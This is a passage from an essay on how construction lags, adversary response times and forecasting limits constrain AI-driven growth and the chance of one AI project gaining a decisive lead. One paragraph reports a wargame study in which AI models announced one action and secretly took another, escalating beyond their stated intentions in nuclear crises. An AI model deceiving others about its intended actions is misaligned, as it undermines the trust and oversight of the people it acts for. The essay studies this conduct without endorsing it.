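g = g₀ × e^(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes waiting more costly. With g₀ at 0.8 a year, the formula gives:

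| Lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months |
| 3 months | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months |

This model simplifies by giving every product the same lag. Binder's full calculation applies the same factor to each good and allows buildings and equipment to have different lags. With a two-year lag for buildings and none for equipment, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.49, a doubling time of 17 months.

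A two-year lag is compatible with a doubling time of less than two years because work on new factories starts before earlier ones open. This is the third lever, overlapping rounds, applied to a whole economy.

The average lag is also shorter than the construction time, because builders use materials gradually. Some materials sit idle for the whole project and others for only a few days. If spending is steady over a six-month build, the average dollar of capital is tied up for about three months. Most factories now take one to two years to build, but Binder expects robot crews working around the clock to finish most industrial buildings in three to six months.

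### The first doubling is slower

These growth rates apply to an economy already made up mostly of industries that make machines and buildings. Machinery accounts for 17 per cent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy but only about 1 per cent in the United States today. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how quickly the American economy could shift to this mix of industries without lowering anyone's standard of living.

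In this calculation, machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important sectors because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. If factories run day and night and there are no construction lags, utility output doubles in 2.4 years. With a half-year lag and half of all output going into investment, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. With a one-year lag, the first doubling takes nearly six years.

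Robots don't limit this economy's growth for long. Their number passes 20 million after about four years, which Binder finds broadly consistent with Epoch AI's production estimates. The comparison is loose, because Binder counts all robots in existence while Epoch AI counts those made in a year, but it suggests that the early growth in robots is physically possible.

The calculation starts on the day when AI and robots can do every job, and assumes a perfect planner decides what each industry builds. Real companies would make mistakes, wait for permits and compete for the same equipment. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown such growth to be possible but thinks this is very little evidence of how likely it is.

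Binder argues that if robots could do all but one task in 20, the people freed from the other 19 could take on the remaining one, and production could grow about 20-fold before it ran short of workers. The increase would be smaller if the remaining task required rare skills.

### Could doublings take only weeks?

An *industrial explosion* is accelerating growth in physical production, driven by robots and factories that make more of themselves. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages it might go through as technology improves.

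At first, AI directs human workers. Cameras and microphones let it advise each person in real time, and it coordinates whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better individual work could double output, better organisation could triple it, and people moving from office jobs to physical ones could double it again. They round the total to about tenfold. This stage can begin before good robots exist, but it ends once people are working about as productively as they can.

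Robots then take over the physical work, and their number initially doubles about once a year. This estimate is based partly on American manufacturers, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, if they had produced only new buildings and equipment, they would have matched their existing stock in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect constant operation and better management to cut this to a year or less, which is close to Binder's result. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

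In the final stage, tiny machines build things at the scale of atoms. Small things, such as bacteria, can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think machines that copy themselves might eventually double in days or weeks.

They expect doublings to speed up because manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they make more of something. From such trends in other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the pace of growth doubled. If the pace doubled after every three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. The total would be less than six years, however many doublings followed.

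Energy would limit the number of robots. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoid robots if they were as efficient as human bodies. That is a billion times as many humanoids as had ever been made when they wrote, so reaching it would take about 30 doublings. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the last doublings would take hours. If it halved only after every five, they would take about a week.

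Construction lags weaken this argument, because the experience curves that Davidson and Hadshar use measure cost. The one-good model shows how much the difference matters:

| Robots and factories | Lag | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| At today's cost | 3 months | 12 months |
| 10 times cheaper | 3 months | 2.4 months |
| 100 times cheaper | 3 months | 4 weeks |
| 10 times cheaper | 9 days | 5 weeks |

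If costs fall a hundredfold but the lag stays at three months, growth is only about 13 times as fast. Doublings of a week or less would therefore require both much lower costs and much shorter building times. Small machines might achieve both, but nobody has built anything like those in the final stage. Davidson and Hadshar note that if one kind of equipment gets cheaper slowly, it could slow the growth of everything else.

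### Are advanced chips the slow part?

Advanced chips are an obvious candidate for a bottleneck. A new fab takes years of building and learning, and it depends on machines that few companies can make. The input-output tables can hide this problem because they group the most advanced chips with the rest of electronics, and the machines that print them with the rest of machinery. If production of those chips and machines can grow only slowly, the industry averages will overstate how fast production can grow.

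Binder, commenting as djbinder on the online forum LessWrong, replied that chips are a small share of the physical capital a robot economy needs, so the economy can compensate for long waits by building more chip capacity. If the economy doubled every year and a fab took three years from the first plans to full output, companies would have to start enough fabs today to meet eight times the present demand. That would be a huge burden if chips were half the economy, but data centres account for only about 0.5 per cent of output in Binder's model.

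This is a good answer for an economy that has been growing fast for some time, but it doesn't help much at the start. A company that decides today to build a fab can't open it for well over a year, even in Taiwan, so the early chips have to come from fabs that already exist or are under construction. The industry association SEMI (2025) expected construction to start in 2025 on 18 fabs, not all of them for advanced chips, and most to open in 2026 or 2027.

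Whether that is enough depends on how much computing each robot needs. Binder uses an estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second can match a human brain, and a server with eight AI chips performs about 30 times as many. Ten million robots would then need about 330,000 servers, or 2.7 million chips, and Nvidia already sells millions of AI chips a year. But plausible estimates for the brain span four orders of magnitude. At the highest estimate, the same robots would need about 270 million chips and would have to wait for new fabs, unless better software reduced the computing they need.

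Binder agreed that growth could slow a lot if AI needed 1,000 times more computing than assumed, though probably not for long, because the cost of running AI keeps falling. Binder doubted that chips would be the bottleneck, but had not studied the question in detail and acknowledged that such a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry.

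## Can the wait for an adversary's response be shortened?

A rival army, company or government can delay its response on purpose, keep it secret or fake one, whereas concrete hardens at the same rate whoever is waiting for it. The rival also learns from every move against it, so the same move may not work twice.

This makes a single opponent a poor subject for experiments. Suppose planners want to try 20 small provocations to see how a rival reacts, and each has a 10 per cent chance of alerting the rival that it is being tested. The chance that the rival is still unaware after all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Once it knows, its reactions show only how it behaves under a known test. If the planners try all 20 on the same day, they save time but can't tell which provocation caused which reaction. The statistical designs that measure seven factors in eight experiments don't help, because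 they need eight similar subjects.

Probing many independent opponents works much better. A company can try 20 sales pitches on 20 groups of customers in one day, and a customer who sees through one pitch doesn't affect the other tests. A large population of AI instances could run thousands of such tests at once. But opponents stop being independent when they share information, as computer security companies do when they publish details of attacks.

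### Boyd's loop

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and strategist, described conflict as a repeating cycle in which each side observes, orients (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. This cycle is now known as the *OODA loop*. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was using the phrase "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s but never wrote down what the loop was, and in 1989 he still described it as a simple sequence. His sketch from the 1990s added feedback between the stages and a shortcut from orienting straight to acting, for people who know a situation well enough to act without stopping to decide.

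Faster thinking shortens some stages much more than others:

| Stage | Example from a drone war | What faster thinking can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Wait until the enemy uses a new drone, then recover a wreck | Sorting the data, but not the wait for the drone to appear |
| Orient | Work out how the drone avoids jamming | Most of it |
| Decide | Choose a countermeasure | Most of it, unless people have to approve the choice |
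| Act | Build the countermeasure, deliver it and train crews | Design and software, but little of the building and transport |

Suppose each side needs two weeks to observe, two to orient and decide, and four to act. A full exchange, in which one side makes a move and the other answers it, takes 16 weeks. If one side orients and decides instantly, the exchange still takes 14 weeks, because that side still has to observe and act, and it can't speed up its opponent.

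A slow opponent is a problem mainly for someone who needs to see its response before planning the next step. Someone who already has an advantage can keep using it while the opponent delays. This is why Boyd wanted to get "inside" the opponent's loop by acting again before the opponent had finished responding to the last move. The response would then fit a situation that no longer existed.

An army can also lengthen its opponent's loop. The Council on Foreign Relations article *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* describes how Ukraine did this in the spring of 2026. Ukrainian drones hit radar and jamming sites and disrupted communications, so Russian commanders knew less about what was happening.

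### How long armies take to adapt

In 1940 German bombers found British cities at night by following radio beams. In June a British aircraft located the beams of the first system, Knickebein. The British began jamming them with adapted hospital equipment, and by September they had purpose-built jammers that made the system unreliable. But the Germans had already started using a more precise system, X-Gerät, in August. The first jammers against it sent the wrong tone and did little to hinder the raid on Coventry on 14 November. British engineers found the error by examining a bomber that had crashed on the coast that month.

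The third system, Y-Gerät, used a signal that the aircraft sent back to a ground station to measure the bomber's distance. British intelligence had learned of it in advance, and the jammers were ready when the Germans began using it on a large scale in early 1941. To hide their response, the British rebroadcast the signal from a television transmitter in London, at first so weakly that the Germans noticed only that their measurements were poor. Aircrews and ground stations blamed each other's equipment. The first two systems each gave the Germans roughly three months of good use, but the third gave them much less because the British had done their observing and orienting early.

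Adaptation in Ukraine has been at least as fast. The drone expert Samuel Bendett estimates that both sides develop new drones and defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. The war correspondent David Kirichenko said the cycle typically takes a few months, and at times a few weeks.

Some of these changes are small. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which draws on interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers, reports that small attack drones in 2023 mostly used two radio bands, near 868 and 915 megahertz. As jamming spread, drone makers moved to other frequencies, and by 2025 the drones used a range from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, more than the available jammers could cover. Other drones now trail a thin glass fibre that carries their signals, so radio jamming doesn't affect their controls.

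Bigger changes take longer to counter. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, writes that Russia began using more jet-powered drones just as Ukraine was getting closer to managing the slower ones. In early summer 2026 Ukraine stopped only 50 to 60 per cent of the jet-powered drones. Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, reports that the rate had reached 77.4 per cent by December, according to the Ukrainian General Staff. The share getting through had fallen by about half in a few months. Russia was already preparing its next change before then. In September, Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*, reported that Russian drones would probably carry new antennas to resist jamming that month.

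### Software flaws

Computer security has some of the shortest response times, at least for attackers. When a company discovers a flaw in its software, it releases a repair that customers have to install. In 2018, attackers began using a flaw an average of 63 days after the repair came out, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In 2025, they began about seven days before the repair came out, on average, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026).

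Customers take much longer. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches looked at flaws in the devices that connect organisations to the internet. Organisations had fully repaired only about 54 per cent of these flaws, and the median repair took 32 days. AI could write many repairs within minutes, but a hospital or power company may still have to test each one and find a safe time to restart its machines.

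Victims can't respond to an attack they haven't noticed. The median time before anyone detected an intruder fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 14 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days for spies, who try hard to stay hidden.

Criminals have also saved a lot of time by preparing in advance. One group often breaks in and hands its access to another. The median time for this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly prepares everything the second will need. This is an example of the third lever, overlapping rounds, which doesn't require anyone to think faster.

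### Procurement and diplomacy

Peacetime institutions adapt far more slowly than armies at war. Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler (2026) report a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that its industry improves its products weekly, while European firms need three to five years to certify minor upgrades. The manufacturer has an interest in the comparison, but the US Government Accountability Office also found long delays in 2025, when major American weapons programmes were expected to take almost 12 years to deliver a first usable version. Most of this difference comes from rules, budgets and a lack of urgency, which a government can change if it feels threatened. A rival that took years to respond in peacetime may therefore take weeks in a war.

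Technology has already removed one wait in diplomacy, the time it takes to get a message through. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct line the next year. But their first treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons took from November 1969 to May 1972 to negotiate. AI could draft proposals and check their consequences overnight, but each government would still have to win over its own generals, legislators and allies. A government that expects its position to improve may also choose to stall.

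### Simulated opponents

Armies have long used wargames to learn how an opponent might respond without waiting for it to act. In a NATO exercise described in NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI system played the adversary in a crisis over a Russian drilling platform near Svalbard, and five turns covered about 24 hours of events.

Games with human players cost hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars each, according to CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*. An article in War on the Rocks says that players' backgrounds and moods affect the results, and that games push players to act when real leaders might do nothing. Controlling for these effects would take more games than even a well-funded programme could run. AI players could play that many, but like the simulations of cells and robots, they are useful only if they behave like what they simulate.

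Language models are fairly good at predicting how people react on average. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans of economics experiments whose results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect in the other papers every time. The models also gave wider ranges for effects that proved harder to predict, so a planner could tell to some extent which forecasts to trust.

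Language models are much worse at predicting how particular kinds of people will react. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, playing the participants. One experiment tested whether people take more risks when they think in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. When the simulated participants discussed the problem in groups, the effects went in the same direction as in human groups in five of six comparisons. But they also checked 108 ways a personal characteristic might strengthen or weaken someone's reaction. The human data showed six such differences and the simulated data showed 11, and none of them matched. This matters when the adversary is a single leader, whose reaction may be far from the average.

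Simulated participants also added little to real ones. Adding the simulated answers to a quarter of the human results reduced the average error only from 0.086 to 0.085.

Other tests found similar weaknesses. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models got the direction of several effects right but didn't consistently get their size right. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) asked 45 models to predict how groups of people would divide their answers to a question. The best model scored 40.8, on a scale where 100 is a perfect prediction and 0 is the score for assuming that every answer is equally popular. Letting models think longer didn't help. Those models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

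AI systems can also forecast real events, including wars and elections. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The comparison relies on human forecasts last collected in 2024. Professional forecasters still did slightly better than AI systems in an early 2026 tournament, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

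In almost all of these tests, nobody was trying to make the forecast wrong. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models play 21 nuclear crises against each other. In every turn, each model predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action. About 30 per cent of the actions didn't match the announcement. Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake, which built trust. Once the crisis became nuclear, its actions often went further than it had announced.

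In games without a deadline, the models predicted each other fairly well, with average errors between 85 and 149 points on an escalation scale that ran up to 1,000. Their predictions were much less accurate when there was a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended games because it was so restrained, but when it faced defeat by a fixed date, it escalated sharply and won six of eight. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one game, Gemini 3 Flash noted that the other side's empty threats might conceal a real attack, but predicted that none would come.

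Payne's models played each other, so the games don't show how well AI would predict a human leader. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared how 107 national security experts and simulated players responded to a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the simulated players were significantly more aggressive than the experts and took little account of what kind of opponent they faced. Nobody can run the real crisis many times to find out which simulation is best.

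### Plans that work against any reply

Planners can sometimes avoid predicting the opponent by choosing a plan that works tolerably well whatever it does. The standard rule, called *maximin*, is to find each plan's result against the worst possible reply and choose the plan for which that result is best:

best plan = max over plans p of [ min over replies r of value(p, r) ]

Suppose an army can afford one defence against drones, and these invented figures are the percentage of drones each would stop:

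| Defence | Enemy changes nothing | Enemy changes frequency | Enemy switches to glass fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammer for one frequency | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Jammer for many frequencies | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Guns and nets | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Under maximin, planners would choose guns and nets, which always stop 40 per cent. But if the chances of the three replies are 50, 40 and 10 per cent, the jammer for many frequencies would stop more on average, 59 per cent. Maximin also covers only the replies that planners have thought of. Without the last column, they would choose the jammer for many frequencies, which stops no fibre-guided drones.

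In games with fixed rules, computers can consider every reply. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta published a strategy for a two-player form of poker. It was so close to perfect that a person could play against it for a lifetime without being sure of gaining an edge. The program learned the strategy by playing against itself, without any data from human opponents.

This works less well with more players. In the board game Diplomacy, an AI system trained only against itself became superhuman at a two-player version. In the full seven-player game, a system trained the same way developed a style that didn't fit with that of players trained on human games. With several players, the best move depends on the others' habits and alliances, which a player can't work out by reasoning alone. International politics also has many players, and they can change the rules.

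### When the opponent also uses AI

The opponent may have fast AI systems too. Kasapoglu, in a report for the Hudson Institute, describes how AI already helps connect drones, sensors, jamming and human commanders in Ukraine. If both sides in the earlier 16-week example did their thinking instantly, a full exchange would take 12 weeks. Each side would learn the other's reply sooner, but would have six weeks instead of eight to exploit an advantage, which is too short for an attack that takes seven weeks to prepare and carry out.

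The change would be much greater where the reply is mainly software. If the opponent needed a week to notice a new kind of jamming and a day to update its drones, the advantage would last eight days. A reply that requires new factories or equipment would still take months. A case in between began on 1 February 2026, when SpaceX blocked Russian use of its Starlink satellite internet in Ukraine. ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that the block quickly reduced Russia's ability to hit distant supply lines. Russian forces began looking for substitutes, but AI advice couldn't have given them another satellite network.

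Someone who expects a quick response can save an advantage until they are ready to make full use of it. By 1942 the British knew that bombers could blind German radar by dropping strips of metal foil. They held the method back for more than a year, largely because they feared that Germany would copy it. German scientists had discovered the method independently, and their leaders had kept it secret for the same reason. When the British used it against Hamburg in July 1943, they lost only 12 of 791 bombers on the first night. German night fighters soon changed their tactics, and within months they had a new radar that the foil barely affected.

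## Would waiting stop one AI project from pulling decisively ahead?

How much a leading AI project could finish before its rivals caught up would depend on how long it had to wait for work in laboratories, data centres and factories.

### How much waiting do the forecasts allow?

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei lists five factors that would still limit it:

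- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals, hardware and people
- a lack of data, as in particle physics, where theorists have more theories than accelerators can test
- intrinsic complexity, which makes chaotic systems hard to predict far ahead
- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
- physical laws, such as the speed of light

Complexity and physical laws mostly put some results out of reach, while the other three limits cause delays. Amodei expects the limits to restrict AI most at first and less later, as AI finds ways around them, such as a cell test that replaces an animal test.

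The resulting forecast is 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, or about ten times the usual pace. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the original time. For the forecast to hold, a century of biology could contain at most ten years of waiting that nobody can remove or overlap, even if the AI thinks infinitely fast. If it thinks 100 times as fast as people, the limit is about nine years.

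Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although the speed-up is the same if the 1,000 years are spread over ten. The difference comes from latency. If a treatment takes a year from start to finish and researchers need three successive tries, the shortest path is three years. Thousands of such programmes could run side by side and finish within a decade, but none would finish in the first year.

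Amodei argues that biology contains little unavoidable waiting because perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool, drives more than half of its progress. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, and often could have made them earlier. His example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which comes from a bacterial immune system known since the 1980s, though it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes. The example is weaker than it looks, because some of those years went into collecting data. Scientists noticed the odd repeated DNA in 1987, but they recognised fragments of viruses in it only in 2005, after others had sequenced many more viral genomes.

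MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), reach a similar figure for technology as a whole. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year and AI research effort by at least 25-fold a year. A century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow roughly 600-fold over those ten years, because discoveries get harder to find and researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. In their conservative case, effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, enough for more than 300 years of progress.

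That calculation leaves out experiments and equipment. To allow for them, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a century of progress in a decade would take ten times as much research effort. This implies that enough extra thinking can overcome waiting. But under Amdahl's law, if a fifth of the original time were unavoidable waiting, progress could never be more than five times as fast, even with a ten-million-fold increase in effort.

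Their point about averages is a better answer. Overall progress can be faster than progress in the slowest field, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply most of the century's progress even if medicine hardly advanced. AI instances could also spend their abundant thinking on designing each experiment extremely well and learning more from old data.

But the average speed-up across fields is a poor guide to how much faster a particular project will go. Suppose half of all fields speed up 20-fold and the others not at all. The average pace is then 10.5 times the old one, but a project that needs equal amounts of work from both halves, one after the other, goes only 1.9 times as fast. Someone who wants a new weapon or a missile defence still has to run the necessary tests, even if mathematics has advanced by a century in the meantime.

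The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower pace. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which *Lab vs. Life* quotes at length, predicts that transformative effects will take decades. They divide progress into invention, product development, early adoption, and changes to organisations and laws. Narayanan says that adoption "puts a speed limit on innovation", because each step depends on lessons from the later ones. Inventors often have to wait for people to use one version before they can improve the next.

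Narayanan and Kapoor point out that although 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Binder replies that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. They doubt the comparison, because a computer cost far more to try and its owners may have used it for more hours. The figures are more than two years old.

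They give no multiplier for the pace of progress, but the top rows of this table are closest to their view. The last column assumes that thinking takes no time.

| Forecast | Speed-up | Unavoidable waiting as a share of the original time |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the present pace | 2 times | 50% |
| A century in 25 years | 4 times | 25% |
| A century in a decade | 10 times | 10% |
| 300 years in a decade | 30 times | 3.3% |
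| A century in one year | 100 times | 1% |

The disagreement over whether AI will be a revolution or a fairly ordinary technology is therefore about how much of the work is waiting, roughly a tenth or roughly half. Nobody has measured this share for technology as a whole.

### What fits inside a lead?

A wait that holds up every project equally doesn't shorten anyone's lead. If two projects each need 19 months to build a chip factory and one starts six months earlier, it also finishes six months earlier. Whether the leader pulls decisively ahead depends on how much it can complete before its rivals reach the level it started from.

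| Loop | Length | Completed in six months | Completed in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell experiment | 3 weeks | 8 | 34 |
| Large training run | 3 months | 2 | 8 |
| Wafers through a chip factory | 3 months | 2 | 8 |
| New robot factory in China | 10 months | 0 | 2 |
| New chip factory in Taiwan | 19 months | 0 | 1 |

A six-month lead is long enough for two training runs in a row but not for one new chip factory. By the time the leader's factory opened, its rivals would have had equally good AI for 13 months. In that time, they might have copied the plan, found a way to counter it or begun a larger factory of their own.

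Waiting can also change how much a lead matters. In Davidson's retraining model, an intelligence explosion that would take five months without retraining takes 16 months with it. A rival six months behind would start its own explosion after the leader's five-month one had ended, but it could start with ten months of a 16-month one remaining.

### Why rushing costs more

A leader will try to build faster, and its rivals will try to catch up. *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) explains why both may struggle. It distinguishes a company's stocks, such as know-how or customers' trust, from its flows, such as this year's research budget. A manager can change a flow immediately, but a stock is like the water in a bathtub, which rises only as fast as the tap fills it. Many important stocks aren't for sale, so a company has to build them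 itself.

*Time compression diseconomies* are the extra costs of building a stock quickly. A company that spreads its research spending evenly over two years usually learns more than one that spends the same total in one year. Dierickx and Cool illustrate this with a visitor who admires an English lord's lawn and learns that the secret is to water and mow it for five centuries.

A simple formula shows how the cost can grow. Suppose that

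know-how gained = √(spending per year) × years

Suppose the know-how a company gains each year is proportional to the square root of its annual spending. If spending $4 million a year for two years yields 4 units of know-how, the total cost is $8 million. Gaining the same amount in one year costs $16 million, and doing it in six months costs $32 million, so halving the time doubles the total cost. The square root is an invented assumption, but *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage* derives the same kind of cost from diminishing returns to effort. Almeida Costa, Cool and Dierickx (2018), in *Diseconomies of Time Compression*, relate it partly to cycle time and to limits on how much a company can absorb at once.

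AI would make some kinds of rushing cheap. If an extra year of AI thinking costs almost nothing, a project can afford to waste a thousand years of it to finish sooner. It would still have to pay for the extra machines and materials, and some waits can't be shortened however much it spends.

The difficulty of building know-how quickly protects whoever already has it. An AI company with a long record of training runs has know-how that a newcomer can't gain quickly, and having a lot of it often makes it easier to gain more. But the same company may own no factories while a rival country has spent 40 years learning to run them, so in manufacturing the AI company would have to catch up.

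Stocks also wear out. According to Dierickx and Cool, a lead is extremely hard to keep when an asset loses its value quickly and rushing is expensive, because the leader has to keep rebuilding it. AI models become outdated within months, so a lead in models lasts only as long as the leader keeps improving them. A rival can also make a stock irrelevant. Xerox's extensive network of photocopier repair staff was an advantage until Canon designed copiers that needed much less service. An AI leader might do the same to an opponent's tanks or factories, but it would first have to make and test a substitute.

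### Fast loops and existing factories

A leading project doesn't have to build everything it uses. It could spend its first months on software, where feedback loops are shortest, and then use the results in existing factories. An AI that can send email and place orders can also hire engineers, rent laboratories and direct people who already have the right equipment. Amodei describes a system that has no body but can work through any tool or person it can reach by computer.

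Davidson and colleagues think that an explosion in AI progress driven by software alone could concentrate power in one country or even one company, because whoever has the most chips and the best algorithms would control it. A plan that needs more physical building gives more people the chance to refuse to help. If progress also depended on better chip technology, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have influence through their parts of the supply chain. If it depended on new factories, many countries would share power, including China and the Gulf states.

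Secrecy might get easier as AI takes over the research. A commenter on the LessWrong post *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would decline sharply, because no human would know the important details. This might lengthen a lead of a few months. Secrecy would work better for algorithms than for factories, which satellites can photograph and hundreds of suppliers know about.

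The leader could also use a short lead to take things that rivals can't easily take back. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention buying up mineral supplies and sites for power plants, filing patents on a huge scale, and influencing regulations. Most of these are quick because they involve contracts and paperwork, but they depend on others honoring the contracts, which a frightened government might not do.

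### Could a leader outgrow everyone else?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers a slower route, in which the leading country grows until its economy is larger than all the others combined. The country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. The analysis sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

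The argument depends on growth that keeps speeding up. If everyone follows the same path and the leader is ahead by a time *L*, its economy is larger than it would be without the lead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

where *d* is the time the economy takes to double. With a constant doubling time, this factor never changes. If doublings get faster, the same lead becomes a larger and larger advantage:

| Doubling time | Advantage from a six-month lead | Advantage from a two-year lead |
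|---|---|---|
| 4.3 years | 1.08 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 16 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 256 times |

The first row uses Binder's estimate for the first doubling of electricity and other utilities. A two-year lead would be worth little in that period.

Suppose the leading country starts with a quarter of the world's output. The others together produce three times as much, so it must more than triple its output relative to theirs to outproduce them. A two-year lead is enough if the doubling time is below about 15 months, which is close to what Binder expects of a fully automated economy using present technology. With a six-month lead, the doubling time must be below 3.8 months.

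Whether one AI project could pull decisively ahead depends largely on how long construction takes. For the one-good economy from the discussion of factories to double every 3.8 months, robots and factories would have to cost about a fifth of what they do today if new ones take three months to start work. They would have to cost about an eighth as much as today if the wait is six months, and about a twenty-fifth if it is a year. A six-month lead in AI would therefore be enough only after large improvements in both the cost and the speed of building, while a two-year lead would require much smaller improvements.

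The leader also has to keep investing to stay ahead. Binder estimates that an economy that puts half of its output into growth would double every 20 months, compared with about 12 for one that reinvests nearly everything. At those rates, a rival of the same original size that starts two years late but reinvests nearly everything would catch up with a leader that reinvests half in three years. If the rival starts six months late, it would catch up in nine months.

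In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state that lost the race to AGI could still win the industrial race. It might ignore objections to new mines and power plants or force its citizens to consume less. A democracy under threat might do the same, as the United States did in the Second World War, but it would have to persuade its voters first.

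They also suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. An economy growing at 2.3 per cent a year does take 30 years to double. But a country could also double its output by building a second copy of all its factories, without inventing anything, so the size of its economy alone is weak evidence of a technological lead.

### Time for rivals to respond

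If a leading project needs years to grow, others have that long to oppose it. The LessWrong commenter thinks that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or maybe months, but only if nobody attacks it or imposes a very strong trade embargo. Those are large exceptions, and an embargo would hurt most at the beginning, when the leader still had to import chipmaking machines, robot gears and metals.

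Rivals might act early because they expected to be too weak later. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a country close to building an effective missile defence could provoke a nuclear attack, since its opponents would soon lose the ability to retaliate. A slower build-up would prolong this dangerous period. A leader that hid its progress might avoid an attack for a while, but it would have fewer opportunities to test its weapons or buy parts abroad.

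Nuclear weapons also add to what the leader must finish before it is decisively ahead. An economy four times as large as all others combined could still lose its cities to a few hundred warheads. Its missile defence would have to stop nearly every missile on the first attempt, and nobody can fully test a defence against an opponent's real arsenal beforehand.

Even if governments have time to respond, they may not use it. They may fail to notice an advance in software, disagree about what it means or decide that a war would be worse than falling behind. Competition also makes it hard for them to agree to stop. Binder argues that if one country refuses to build robot factories, the profits and power go to another that allows them. This makes it unlikely that every country will stay equally slow, but it also gives many countries a reason to build, which makes a monopoly less likely.

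Governments can change the length of a lead directly. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a newer essay by Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes export controls on chips and tighter security at American laboratories. Both measures would lengthen an American lead. The essay also proposes a deal with China that includes a speed limit on using AI to automate AI development, which would reduce how much either side could do with a lead.

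### Does skill learned in a data centre carry over?

Much of the case for one project pulling ahead quickly assumes that an AI that becomes brilliant at software will soon be good at everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor's main counterexample is self-driving cars. The chess program AlphaZero surpassed every human player after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through a cycle of practice and better software, but they had to practise on real roads, and the process took more than two decades.

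A system that works in the laboratory can fail outside it. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations leave much of what their workers know unwritten, so an AI can't learn it by reading.

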